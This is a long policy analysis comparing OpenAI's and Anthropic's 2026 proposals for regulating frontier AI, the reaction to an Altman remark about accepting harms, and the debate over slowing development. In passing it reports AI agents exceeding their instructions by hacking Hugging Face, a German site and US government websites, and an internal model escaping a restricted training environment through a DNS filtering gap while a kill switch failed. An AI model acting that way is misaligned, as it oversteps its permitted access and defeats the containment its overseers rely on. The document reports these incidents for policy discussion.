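Neither company's June proposals fully closed that gap. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for a federal law, limited incident reports to "deployed models", which would have left out the models that attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's definition of a critical safety incident covers stolen weights, catastrophic harm, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurt nobody might not meet any of these conditions.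 OpenAI's August request is stricter on this point than the text of Anthropic's framework, although Amodei's essay asks more broadly for prompt reports of safety incidents in the four risk areas.

On 9 September, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, which covered independent safety assessors, standards for AI auditors, protections for young people who use companion chatbots, and screening by companies that make synthetic DNA. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them and had reconsidered after the recent jump in capabilities. In July he was still warning states against "mission creep" and highly technical reviews.

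OpenAI made these requests just after its models had hacked someone, so it may have wanted to look responsible. But the requests were specific and would cost OpenAI money, and the company says its own new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". By the autumn, its position on state transparency laws was nearly the same as Anthropic's.

### Who has the last word on a release

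The companies disagree about what should happen when an evaluation goes badly. OpenAI wants Congress to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models. Once CAISI had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. But CAISI's role would be to recommend changes, "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the company could release the model without penalty.

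Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model, even with its safeguards working, could substantially help someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI's plan would let its developer release the model anyway, then face public criticism and perhaps lawsuits. Anthropic's plan would let the agency act on that finding alone, directly or through a court. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, calls the power to block or reverse a deployment a "sharply different answer" from OpenAI's.

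OpenAI would leave the decision with developers partly because the science of evaluation is young. A regulator that blocked a release because of a bad test would do harm that would be hard to measure. Delays would also interrupt the staged releases that the company says it learns from. It prefers several sources of expertise to "a single institutional gatekeeper". Anthropic also takes the danger of an overbearing regulator seriously, so its framework includes court enforcement, limits on the regulator's discretion and fast appeals.

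OpenAI's blueprint opens with the claim that democratic governments, rather than private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards. Letting a company release a model against the government's advice conflicts with that principle, because it leaves the most important decision to the company. Publicity might be enough to deter a reckless release, especially by a firm that could lose customers and investors, but it would be least effective at restraining a company desperate to catch up.

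OpenAI's plan is more demanding in one respect, though, because it requires a government evaluation before the release of the most capable models. Anthropic's framework does not clearly require this, so a company could release a model under it before getting an outside assessment.

The gap may also have narrowed since June. Lehane wrote in September that governments should set "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop", and The Next Web reports that he wants a pause mechanism in national law. A mandatory pause could be stronger than a ban on one release, because it would apply to models still in training. But Lehane did not say who could order the pause. Until OpenAI does, its clearest statement remains its June position that the federal evaluator should not block deployments.

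### Federal law over state law

Both companies want Congress to act, but they disagree about what should then happen to state law. OpenAI wants a comprehensive federal law to pre-empt, or override, state laws on "the same frontier safety risks", and to leave matters such as youth protection, electricity and education to the states. Until Congress passes such a law, OpenAI favours what it calls reverse federalism, in which states pass similar laws that Congress later adopts as a national standard.

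Anthropic opposes pre-emption of state law unless the federal law is at least as strong as the strongest measures in its own framework. Even then, Anthropic would have the federal law override state law only for functions that Congress names, such as testing covered models, and would resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states.

The difference could matter a great deal in court if, for example, a state law let victims of a cyberattack sue the developer of the model that carried it out. Because that law concerns a frontier safety risk, a judge might find that OpenAI's wording overrides it, although OpenAI also says that liability for severe harms should remain. Anthropic's wording would expressly preserve the victims' claims, and complying with federal rules would not protect the developer from them.

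The House proposal closest to these ideas is a draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In July, Lehane called it "a productive step forward" and thought many of its provisions worth supporting, but he did not endorse the whole draft. Anthropic's framework implies that any such bill, if weak, should leave the states free to legislate.

Any federal law would also have to settle how much access outside evaluators get to a company's work. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for a yearly audit of compliance and periodic technical assessments by organisations that CAISI has certified. In its own, Anthropic asks for an evaluator who can question the company and publish a disagreement. A stronger arrangement is to embed evaluators from an independent organisation inside the lab, with access like that of its staff. Stanciuc reports that Altman promised such access in September.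 Both companies have since made voluntary arrangements of this kind. Anthropic gave six people from the evaluation group METR employee-like access, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The companies made these arrangements before any federal law required them, and either company can end its own whenever it likes.

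### The White House Accord

Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. They should also make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.

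The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) found no enforcement mechanism. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The text does allow that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei said at the White House that AI had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion.

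The pledges had no deadlines until December. By the end of that month, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

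The accord is weaker than what either company had asked for in June, since both wanted Congress to make testing and outside scrutiny mandatory. Their signatures are therefore little guide to how the two companies differ. They mainly reflect how far both companies were from an administration that opposed new AI safety rules.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (signed September 2025) | Helped to pass it in 2025 | Supported it only after the signature; asked on 21 August 2026 to extend it to models in training and evaluation |
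| Other state laws | Backed New York's RAISE Act and, in early 2026, Illinois's SB 315 | Backed both; endorsed four more California bills on 9 September 2026 |
| Federal pre-emption | June 2026: only under a strong federal law, and only for functions that Congress names | 2 June 2026: for state laws on the same frontier risks, once a comprehensive federal law exists |
| House draft by Obernolte and Trahan | June 2026: any federal law must match its framework's strongest measures before it displaces state law | 15 July 2026: "a productive step forward" |
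| Outside evaluators | June 2026: mandatory, with access to the most capable models and freedom to publish criticism | 2 June 2026: mandatory yearly audits and periodic technical assessments |
| Federal power to block a release | June 2026: Amodei wants it; the framework offers several designs | 2 June 2026: no; by late August Lehane wants a pause mechanism in national law |
| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026; auditor due by 31 December | Signed 29 September 2026; auditor due by 31 December |

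### How much of the daylight is about law

Altman's remarks to Bordelon mostly do not conflict with Anthropic's legal proposals. The scams and ordinary misuse he would tolerate fall outside Anthropic's four risk categories, so the regulator Amodei proposes would not cover them. Major hacks are an exception, because Anthropic's list includes offensive cyber operations. But even there the framework targets catastrophic risks, which Altman also would not accept. Both companies would keep AI on general sale and regulate a handful of large developers.

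The remaining legal differences between the companies are over the power to stop a release and the scope of pre-emption. The first may well matter more than everything they agree on, because it determines what happens in the case they both fear.

Their other differences are in outlook, most clearly on resilience. Altman expects society to build it as the bad things happen. Half of Anthropic's framework is also about resilience, with proposals to stockpile respirators, screen orders for synthetic DNA and help small water utilities repair their software. But Anthropic argues that such defences take years to build and "cannot be stood up in a crisis", so society has to pay for them before the harm occurs. Amodei also expects the rules to tighten as models improve, possibly soon, while Altman warned Bordelon about restriction that goes too far.

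OpenAI's official documents are more cautious than Altman was in the interview. Its blueprint also calls for defences to improve faster than the means of attack, and Lehane's September post ends by warning that the greater risk is "waiting too long" to act, a view close to Amodei's. Part of the gap between Altman's remarks and Anthropic's proposals therefore reflects how Altman talks rather than OpenAI's policy.

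The difference in outlook would have legal consequences when people disagree about whether a particular risk is bounded. For example, an evaluator may think a model could help cause a catastrophe while its developer thinks the safeguards will hold. The government can act on the evaluator's finding under Amodei's plan, whereas the developer can overrule it under OpenAI's June blueprint.

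## How politicians, critics and the press responded

By the end of 5 October, the day after Politico published the interview, Senator Bernie Sanders, Florida's governor Ron DeSantis and the AI critic Gary Marcus had all attacked Altman's remark. They objected to his motives, to his speaking for everyone and to the vagueness of "bad things". The legal differences between OpenAI and Anthropic played almost no part in the response, and none of the three mentioned blocking releases or overriding state law in the words reporters quoted.

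### Self-interest

Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, thought Altman had accidentally revealed what the industry really wants. Sunil reports that Marcus paraphrased the message as "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful".

Marcus was already critical of OpenAI before October. On 8 September, Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI’s Egregious Pattern of Misconduct*, listed nine things he had learned about the company in a week, including a hack of a German website by its agents and signs that OpenAI had known about the hack for weeks without reporting it. Two days later, Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejected the idea that AI could wipe out humanity by 2030 and argued that constant talk of extinction had made things worse, because AI was already doing harm.

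This makes his objection harder for Altman to answer. Altman's exclusion of catastrophic risk may reassure people who fear a disaster, but not someone who worries mainly about the harms of today's AI, which Altman would tolerate.

The accusation is hard to prove as a claim about motive, though, because OpenAI sells access to AI and would favour wide access whether or not Altman cared about people's agency. In August, OpenAI asked for tougher rules in California that would raise its own costs, which counts against the crudest version of the accusation.

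An anonymous social media user complained that tech executives want "all the money and success without any accountability". In the quoted parts of the interview, Altman did not say who should be held accountable when something bad happens.

### An unelected executive

DeSantis said "no dice" to the idea of "a handful of tech oligarchs" making safety decisions for the rest of the country. About a week later, in West Palm Beach, he said of Altman, "I didn't think he got elected to make that decision for us". International Business Times' *DeSantis Criticizes OpenAI's Altman Over Comments Accepting 'Some Bad Things' From AI* (2026) dates that speech to Tuesday 13 October. But Creative Loafing Tampa's *DeSantis blasts Sam Altman for saying world should accept 'some bad things'* (2026) reported his criticism on Monday 12 October, so either the speech was earlier or he criticized Altman more than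 once that week.

In the same speech he questioned AI's benefits, arguing that most businesses will not pay what AI companies charge unless they can make money from the tools. He said hospitals and insurers buy them because they can profit from them, with the patient "getting lost in the shuffle". He gave no figures, but this is a reasonable challenge to Altman's claim that the good will far outweigh the bad, because a large total benefit could still fail to reach the people Altman has in mind.

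DeSantis also called many AI developers "transhumanists" who would be comfortable with machines displacing humans from their central role. That description fits Altman's remark poorly, because Altman argued for accepting some harm so that people would keep their agency.

DeSantis's reaction is weak evidence that the remark changed anyone's mind, because he is a longtime sceptic of AI. Florida was already in court against OpenAI, and earlier in 2026 he had failed to get an AI "bill of rights" through the state legislature. But the objection does cross party lines. DeSantis is a Republican, and Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, said much the same to Axios later in the month. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 24 October 2026) quotes Khanna repeating Altman's sentence and adding, "You cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe."

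DeSantis says that Altman has no authority to decide, which would be true of even an honest executive. Khanna makes a slightly different point, that billionaires can't be trusted, and this would apply even to an elected one.

Altman shares more of this worry than either politician acknowledged. He told Bordelon that leaving AI to a single lab would be unacceptable, and DeSantis's line about oligarchs is a similar complaint aimed at Altman. Altman's remedy is to spread access to the technology, while DeSantis wants legal protections for the people exposed to it.

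### Which bad things?

Sanders posted a clip of the interview and asked Altman which "bad things" he meant, suggesting the loss of tens of millions of jobs, a mass surveillance state, a mental health crisis among children, a global financial crisis and mass extinction. "Pause advanced AI NOW!" he concluded, according to The News International's *US politician slams Sam Altman over 'accept some bad things happening' remark* (2026).

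The question is fair, although the list is loaded. Altman had already ruled out extinction, at least by implication, when he excluded catastrophic risks. He is also unlikely to have had a surveillance state in mind, since it would take away the agency he says he wants to protect. Job losses are harder to rule out. Tens of millions of people could lose their work because businesses use AI as OpenAI intends, without any misuse or loss of control. Altman's own examples were hacks and scams, and the quoted parts of the interview don't show whether he would count mass unemployment as a bounded risk.

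The pause Sanders wants would address only some of the harms he listed. If companies stopped developing more capable models, people could still use existing ones for scams, and businesses could still use them to replace staff. A pause mainly guards against what future models might do. Sanders and Altman were closer on that point than their exchange suggests, because OpenAI had just announced a pause of its own.

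Tom's Guide's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on AI's future*, published on 8 October, included the question "Wait, how bad?" in the line under its headline.

On 31 October, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI and to keep its model pause in place until independent oversight exists. These requests concerned the company's conduct rather than Altman's remark, and unlike Sanders's questions, they gave OpenAI something definite to accept or refuse.

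### Too much attention to executives

On 6 October the journalist Kate Aronoff (2026) objected to the whole conversation in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, an article for The New Republic. She argues that it suits technology executives when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their companies.

Much of the response supports her point. Marcus attacked Altman's motives and Khanna attacked billionaires. Such criticism could continue for years without changing OpenAI's legal duties. But Altman made the remark in an answer about regulation, and the public learned something from it about the rules OpenAI would like. Sanders used it to demand a pause, so attention to an executive's opinions can also help a campaign to regulate his company.

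Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly and a computer scientist, made a criticism closer to what Aronoff seems to want. Responding to a post by OpenAI's Chris Lehane, he said that OpenAI's policy proposals were vague and that the company ultimately wanted to block states from regulating. Legislators can check that claim against OpenAI's documents, unlike the claim that Altman is greedy, which nobody can check.

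Many officials who favour AI also wish its executives would talk less. They told Axios that industry leaders keep warning of disaster when they should be selling the benefits, and sometimes do both in the same appearance. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, found it hard to imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans". Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". In the same month, politicians also criticised Altman for sounding too relaxed about harm.

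Anthropic published a draft AI safety bill that defined a catastrophic incident as one causing 50 or more deaths. Curi reports that the definition drew a backlash, even though state laws in California and elsewhere also define catastrophe partly by deaths. Politicians disliked both that definition and Altman's remark, which named no threshold. Their reaction gives executives an incentive not to say how much harm they would accept, which would leave the public knowing less about what the companies think.

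### Support and silence

The articles that quote critics of the remark don't quote any supporters, but this is weaker evidence of a lack of support than it looks. An outraged politician issues a statement that a reporter can build a story around, while an economist who thinks Altman said something obvious about technology has little reason to comment. On its mildest reading, the remark is close to a truism, and people rarely see a need to defend those.

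The pro-AI officials who spoke to Axios came closest to defending Altman. They complained about how executives talk but did not object to the trade-off itself. President Trump, like Altman, wants light regulation. Forster (2026) reports in the Daily Beast article *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* that Trump had called people who raise safety concerns "Traitors" and had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But Trump was not responding to Altman, and his position goes much further, so his support for light regulation is not much of an endorsement of Altman's remark.

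Some outlets treated the remark as an ordinary policy position. Slashdot's *Sam Altman* (2026) summarised it as accepting some negative consequences in exchange for broader benefits and "widespread public access". Revell's article for Fox Business (2026) was headlined *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*. Both gave Altman's reason along with his conclusion, though this does not amount to agreeing with him.

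In their quoted responses, none of the critics addressed Altman's best argument, his warning that severe restriction could itself go "horribly wrong" by shutting people out. Answering it requires discussing particular rules, which few of them did.

### What Altman and OpenAI said next

OpenAI did not immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment, and International Business Times had no immediate response from Altman or the company to DeSantis's speech. Without withdrawing or explaining the remark, a spokesperson told Axios later in October that OpenAI had engaged with both political parties, the administration, and state legislatures, and was "talking with people around the country" about AI's benefits.

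Altman spoke publicly about a closely related subject within two days of the interview. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*, reported on 6 October that OpenAI would reveal more cases of its models acting without permission, though none as severe as those already public. This would have been a natural moment to say whether such incidents are among the bad things the world should accept. Ranking them by severity suggests that he considers some more serious than others, but it doesn't show how serious an incident he would tolerate.

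In November, on Raj Shamani's podcast, he repeated one part of his reasoning, the danger of concentrated power.

### The headlines and the exception

Altman's sentence was short and striking enough to quote unchanged, as Slashdot and Tom's Guide did. TechSpot stayed close to it. The Next Web carelessly invented a quotation but barely changed his meaning, whereas Futurism changed it considerably by referring to suffering. Tangermann then wrote in his opening sentence that Altman was not afraid to "throw humanity under the bus". Wheatley's headline for SiliconANGLE told people to accept that bad things will happen "if they want AI", which combines Altman's forecast with his recommendation. The Daily Beast's headline called his remark terrifying without indicating what it was.

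In a summary of the article, Fox Business wrongly described Altman as "pushing back against Anthropic's call for slower AI development". He had publicly backed that call three weeks earlier, and his disagreement with Anthropic in the interview was about regulation. A second Fox Business summary, written for social media, was among the most accurate because it named misuse, scams and hacks as the risks he had in mind.

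None of these headlines mentioned that Altman had excluded catastrophic risks. How soon readers learned of it depended on the outlet:

| Report | Headline wording | Where the exception appears |
|---|---|---|
| Sunil, The American Bazaar | "should accept ‘some bad things’ in exchange for AI benefits" | In the page summary and again in the article |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune | "has to accept some ‘bad things’ happening with AI" | In the page summary, then in the second half of the article |
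| Stanciuc, The Next Web | "should accept some harm from AI" | Soon after the main quotation |
| Forster, The Daily Beast | "AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation" | About halfway through |
| International Business Times | "Accepting 'Some Bad Things' From AI" | In the third paragraph |
| The News International | "'accept some bad things happening' remark" | Nowhere |

The omission was most misleading in The News International, which took its version of the sentence from Sanders's clip. That version also stops before Altman mentions people's agency, so readers saw a senator ask whether Altman would accept mass extinction, with no sign that he had ruled out catastrophe or offered any reason beyond the technology's benefits.

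Elsewhere, anyone who read the article could easily find the exception, and including it would not have answered most of the critics. DeSantis complained that nobody elected Altman, an objection that applies to small risks as well as large ones, and Marcus was concerned with harms well short of catastrophe.

### How much of this was public anger

The reaction came mostly from politicians and the press. Sanders, DeSantis and Khanna each had a cause that the remark helped. Curi reports that many Democrats see AI executives' gaffes as a chance for an easy political win. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, told Axios that his party should "go on offense" over the industry's political money and its data centres.

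There is very little evidence of how ordinary people responded. The News International quoted two anonymous social media users, one of whom warned Altman that something bad could happen to him. Both quotes came from an article about criticism of the remark, so they are not evidence of how common such views are.

Public distrust of AI predates the interview. In August the Washington Examiner was already describing a rising backlash against the industry and its data centres, and Altman said then that AI leaders had done a poor job of explaining the benefits. A poll that Curi cited in October found that most Americans see AI as bad for society. Politicians therefore had good reason to expect a receptive audience when they attacked Altman. But the poll measured opinion of AI in general, so it cannot separate anger at his remark from existing unease, and it is not evidence that the remark turned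 the public against AI.

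## Altman's support for a slowdown and what OpenAI did

Three weeks before the Politico interview, Altman publicly agreed that AI companies should slow down. He was endorsing an essay that Amodei had published on 12 September.

### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked companies to increase the capabilities of their AI models more slowly. He said this did not mean halting training or technical progress, and he expected progress to "still seem fast".

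He gave two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI. He thought this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the models. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, did not dispute the danger in his commentary of the same title, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but he doubted that the proposed measures would address it.

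Amodei saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, when campaigners first asked for a pause, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models then could not deceive, cheat or hack to any significant degree, so studying them for such dangers was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can do these things, and he now believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. That figure is a total delay, so a company cannot work out from it how much more slowly to train its next model.

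He proposed three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thought some of this would need government support to be legal.
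3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, gives his suggested starting point, a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

He also set a limit on the slowdown. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes his warning that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow by more than their lead over China. This may conflict with the extra year or two. If the lead were, hypothetically, eight months, American companies could slow down by eight months at most, unless China slowed too or export controls on chips lengthened the lead.

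On 30 November, Amodei (2026) became more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still called a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposed a legal speed limit on self-improvement, under which a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model in research on later ones. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), which discusses the essay, gives the wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own and postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

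Amodei admitted that fourteen days is short. In *Today's AI safety posts*, the software developer Manton Reece (2026) thought it would still stop a new model from immediately improving the next one without review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was much less satisfied. He agreed with Amodei about keeping state laws and liability, but considered even Anthropic's best safety practice "woefully inadequate" and objected that the company was racing towards superintelligence to set a good example.

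### What Altman promised

Altman replied on X at 12:30 p.m. Eastern time, two and a half hours after the essay appeared. Elon Musk had already posted that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave his support that evening.

*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces Altman's four-sentence post. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. He called employee-like access for independent evaluators "a great idea", said OpenAI "will do the same", and promised more details soon.

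The access was Altman's only definite promise. He did not say how much OpenAI would slow down, when it would start or which models the slowdown would affect. He did not mention coordination with rivals, new laws or China. He also did not mention the evaluators' right to publish their findings without the company's editorial control, which Anthropic had included in its own offer.

*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s exclusive interview with Fortune’s Alyson Shontell* (Shontell, 2026) reports that, the day before the essay appeared, Altman alluded to a pact with industry peers to slow down while safety work caught up. It reports that he also asked for common standards for developing, testing and monitoring models, and for cooperation between the United States and China. So he was not simply echoing Amodei. But he never quantified the slowdown, and a company can claim to be going slower than it otherwise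 would have without anyone being able to check.

### How fast models improve and how widely people use them

Supporting a slowdown is consistent with accepting some harm. A company could stop improving its models and keep selling the current ones to everyone, including some people who use them for scams. It could also train stronger models as fast as possible and let nobody outside the company use them. Altman wants slower progress at the frontier and wide public access to the models that already exist.

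The slowdown helps Altman's case for tolerating harm. He wants the world to accept risks that people understand, and people need time with a model to understand its risks. If a much stronger model arrives every few months, banks and hospitals will always be adjusting to the previous one.

The two positions conflict when a company has finished a model but not released it, because its own staff then have better AI than anyone else. Delaying training creates no such gap. Someone with Altman's views should therefore prefer slower training to withholding finished models for longer, and should care about what a lab does with an unreleased model, which Amodei's waiting period addresses.

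Altman's forecast about good and bad uses also weakens the case for a slowdown. If people do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI, then delaying a better model by a month presumably forgoes far more good than the bad it prevents. Only the catastrophic risks that he excludes from the bargain can justify the delay. Anyone who shares his optimism but doubts the catastrophes has little reason to slow down, and President Trump is roughly in that position. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Associated Press) that Trump thinks fears about AI are overblown, and quotes him as refusing to start "putting on brakes".

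Wide use also pays for faster development. As more people subscribe to a model, its maker has more money to train the next one and more customers it could lose by falling behind. A company that followed both halves of Altman's position would have to collect that revenue without spending it on faster development.

### The two training pauses

OpenAI paused for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, before Altman endorsed the essay. That counts in his favour, since slowing down was not yet popular. But two weeks is far less than Amodei wanted, and OpenAI would need 26 such pauses to gain one extra year.

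The second pause came on 25 or 26 September, before the White House Accord and the publication of the Politico interview. Condon reports that OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. A different incident seems to have been the more direct cause. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) cites OpenAI's incident report, which links the pause to an internal research model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September. The model had found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. According to the headline, OpenAI's kill switch then failed.

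OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again. This is more open-ended than a fixed two-week stop because it depends on a condition rather than a date. However, the condition is OpenAI's own confidence. The statement did not name the safeguards or give any outsider a say in whether they were good enough, although Altman had promised two weeks earlier to let outsiders in.

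Both pauses were responses to something that had gone wrong. Pausing after a failure is better than carrying on, but a company that does so may still be moving too fast between pauses. Amodei was asking for a slower pace overall, so that companies would find fewer of their problems by accident. Anthropic's six-week delay is closer to what he asked for. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Amodei said no particular security incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights.

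### The outside assessors

Altman at least partly kept his promise on evaluators about two months after he made it. In mid-November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Whether this is "the same" as Anthropic's arrangement depends on its scope. Under the terms Anthropic announced in October, the company cannot veto reports by the METR staff it admitted, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI has involved more organisations, but the agreed scope may give them a much narrower view of the company than an employee has. For example, an assessor who may examine only finished models could not tell whether a training run had gone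 ahead too soon.

OpenAI was probably not looking for a flattering report, since the assessors it picked included Transluce and METR. Condon reports that Transluce said publicly in September that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. METR had investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to the whole model. He points out that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank that ignores them. METR has no such power over Anthropic, and none of the four assessors has it over OpenAI. They can usefully tell the public that a company is going too fast, but they cannot make it slow down.

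### New products and the loss data

OpenAI kept releasing products during the autumn. It launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, and by 24 November it had published laboratory results from GPT-6.2 in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026). On 2 December it gave subscribers paying $20 a month access to Dots, personal agents that can browse, send email and make purchases, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026).

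These launches do not show that Altman broke his word. Dots had been available to customers on more expensive plans since September, so the December launch widened access to an existing product, and Altman says he wants wider access. GPT-6.2 is a newer model, but a company can often improve an existing model without another large pretraining run. Anthropic also released new models in November, two months after its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

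*Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, provides better evidence in its record of the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. For each token, a word or piece of a word, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that comes next. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one in two, the loss falls to about 0.69 and the perplexity to 2.

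In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR used the record to calculate that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power, would suggest a slowdown instead. This strongly supports Amodei's claim that progress has accelerated. It also means that OpenAI would have to cut its current rate by about 86% to return to the old one. If it only halved the current rate, its loss would still fall three and a half times as fast as before.

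The figure cannot show whether OpenAI slowed down after 12 September, because the period it covers began months earlier. A given fall in loss also does not correspond to a fixed gain in any particular ability. But nothing in the figure suggests that OpenAI was already holding back in 2026, and the company wrote in its own post that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. OpenAI did not say in the post what it would do if that happened, as it might have if it had firmly decided to go slower.

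Publishing the record was still useful, because companies cannot agree to limit their speed, or prove that they have, without some way to measure it. Reece thinks OpenAI clearly wants Anthropic to publish the same information. The two companies' figures would be comparable only if both tested their models on the same text, since some code is easier to predict than other code.

### Limits on how smart AI becomes

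On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Brockman responded with a proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but asks for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want AI labs to agree on these limits, with safeguards in place before each increase.

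As Reece observes, Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, and Altman and Brockman with how much smarter than people it should become. A company could obey Altman and Brockman's limit while advancing at full speed until it reached that limit. But the limit would still apply after a slowdown ended, while Amodei's waiting periods don't cap what a company may eventually build. The two ideas would work better together than separately. Neither Altman's X post that day nor the passages of the proposal that reporters quoted include a way to measure a model's intelligence against a person's.

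Altman justified the limits as a way to preserve people's agency and control of their future. In October he had used agency as a reason to accept some harm. He seems to believe consistently that people lose agency both when someone withholds AI from them and when AI surpasses them by too much.

Landymore was unimpressed that the head of one of the biggest AI labs was worried about the pace of AI, and wrote, "If only there was someone who could do something about it."

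### Why sceptics doubt the slowdown

The sceptics mostly point to what the companies stand to gain. On 13 September, 51 days before the midterm elections, Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) allows that the call for pacing may be sincere but adds that frontier labs would benefit strategically from time to reduce the "overhangs" that rapid model improvement has created. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that the industry should not police itself, however genuine Amodei's concern, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while warning of disaster.

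On that last point Altman did better than Amodei. He told Shontell that a share sale would be "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and would not happen until 2027, while Anthropic went ahead with its own. Postponing the sale keeps OpenAI away from public shareholders who might press for speed, but it does not itself slow any research.

On the night of 12 September, David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". That is a fairer test than guessing at motives. OpenAI has since paused training, admitted assessors and published its loss data, though no law required it to. This answers the charge that Altman's endorsement was empty. It shows that OpenAI will pause to fix problems and let others observe its work, but there is still no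 public evidence that it has chosen to develop AI more slowly.

### The cost of slowing alone

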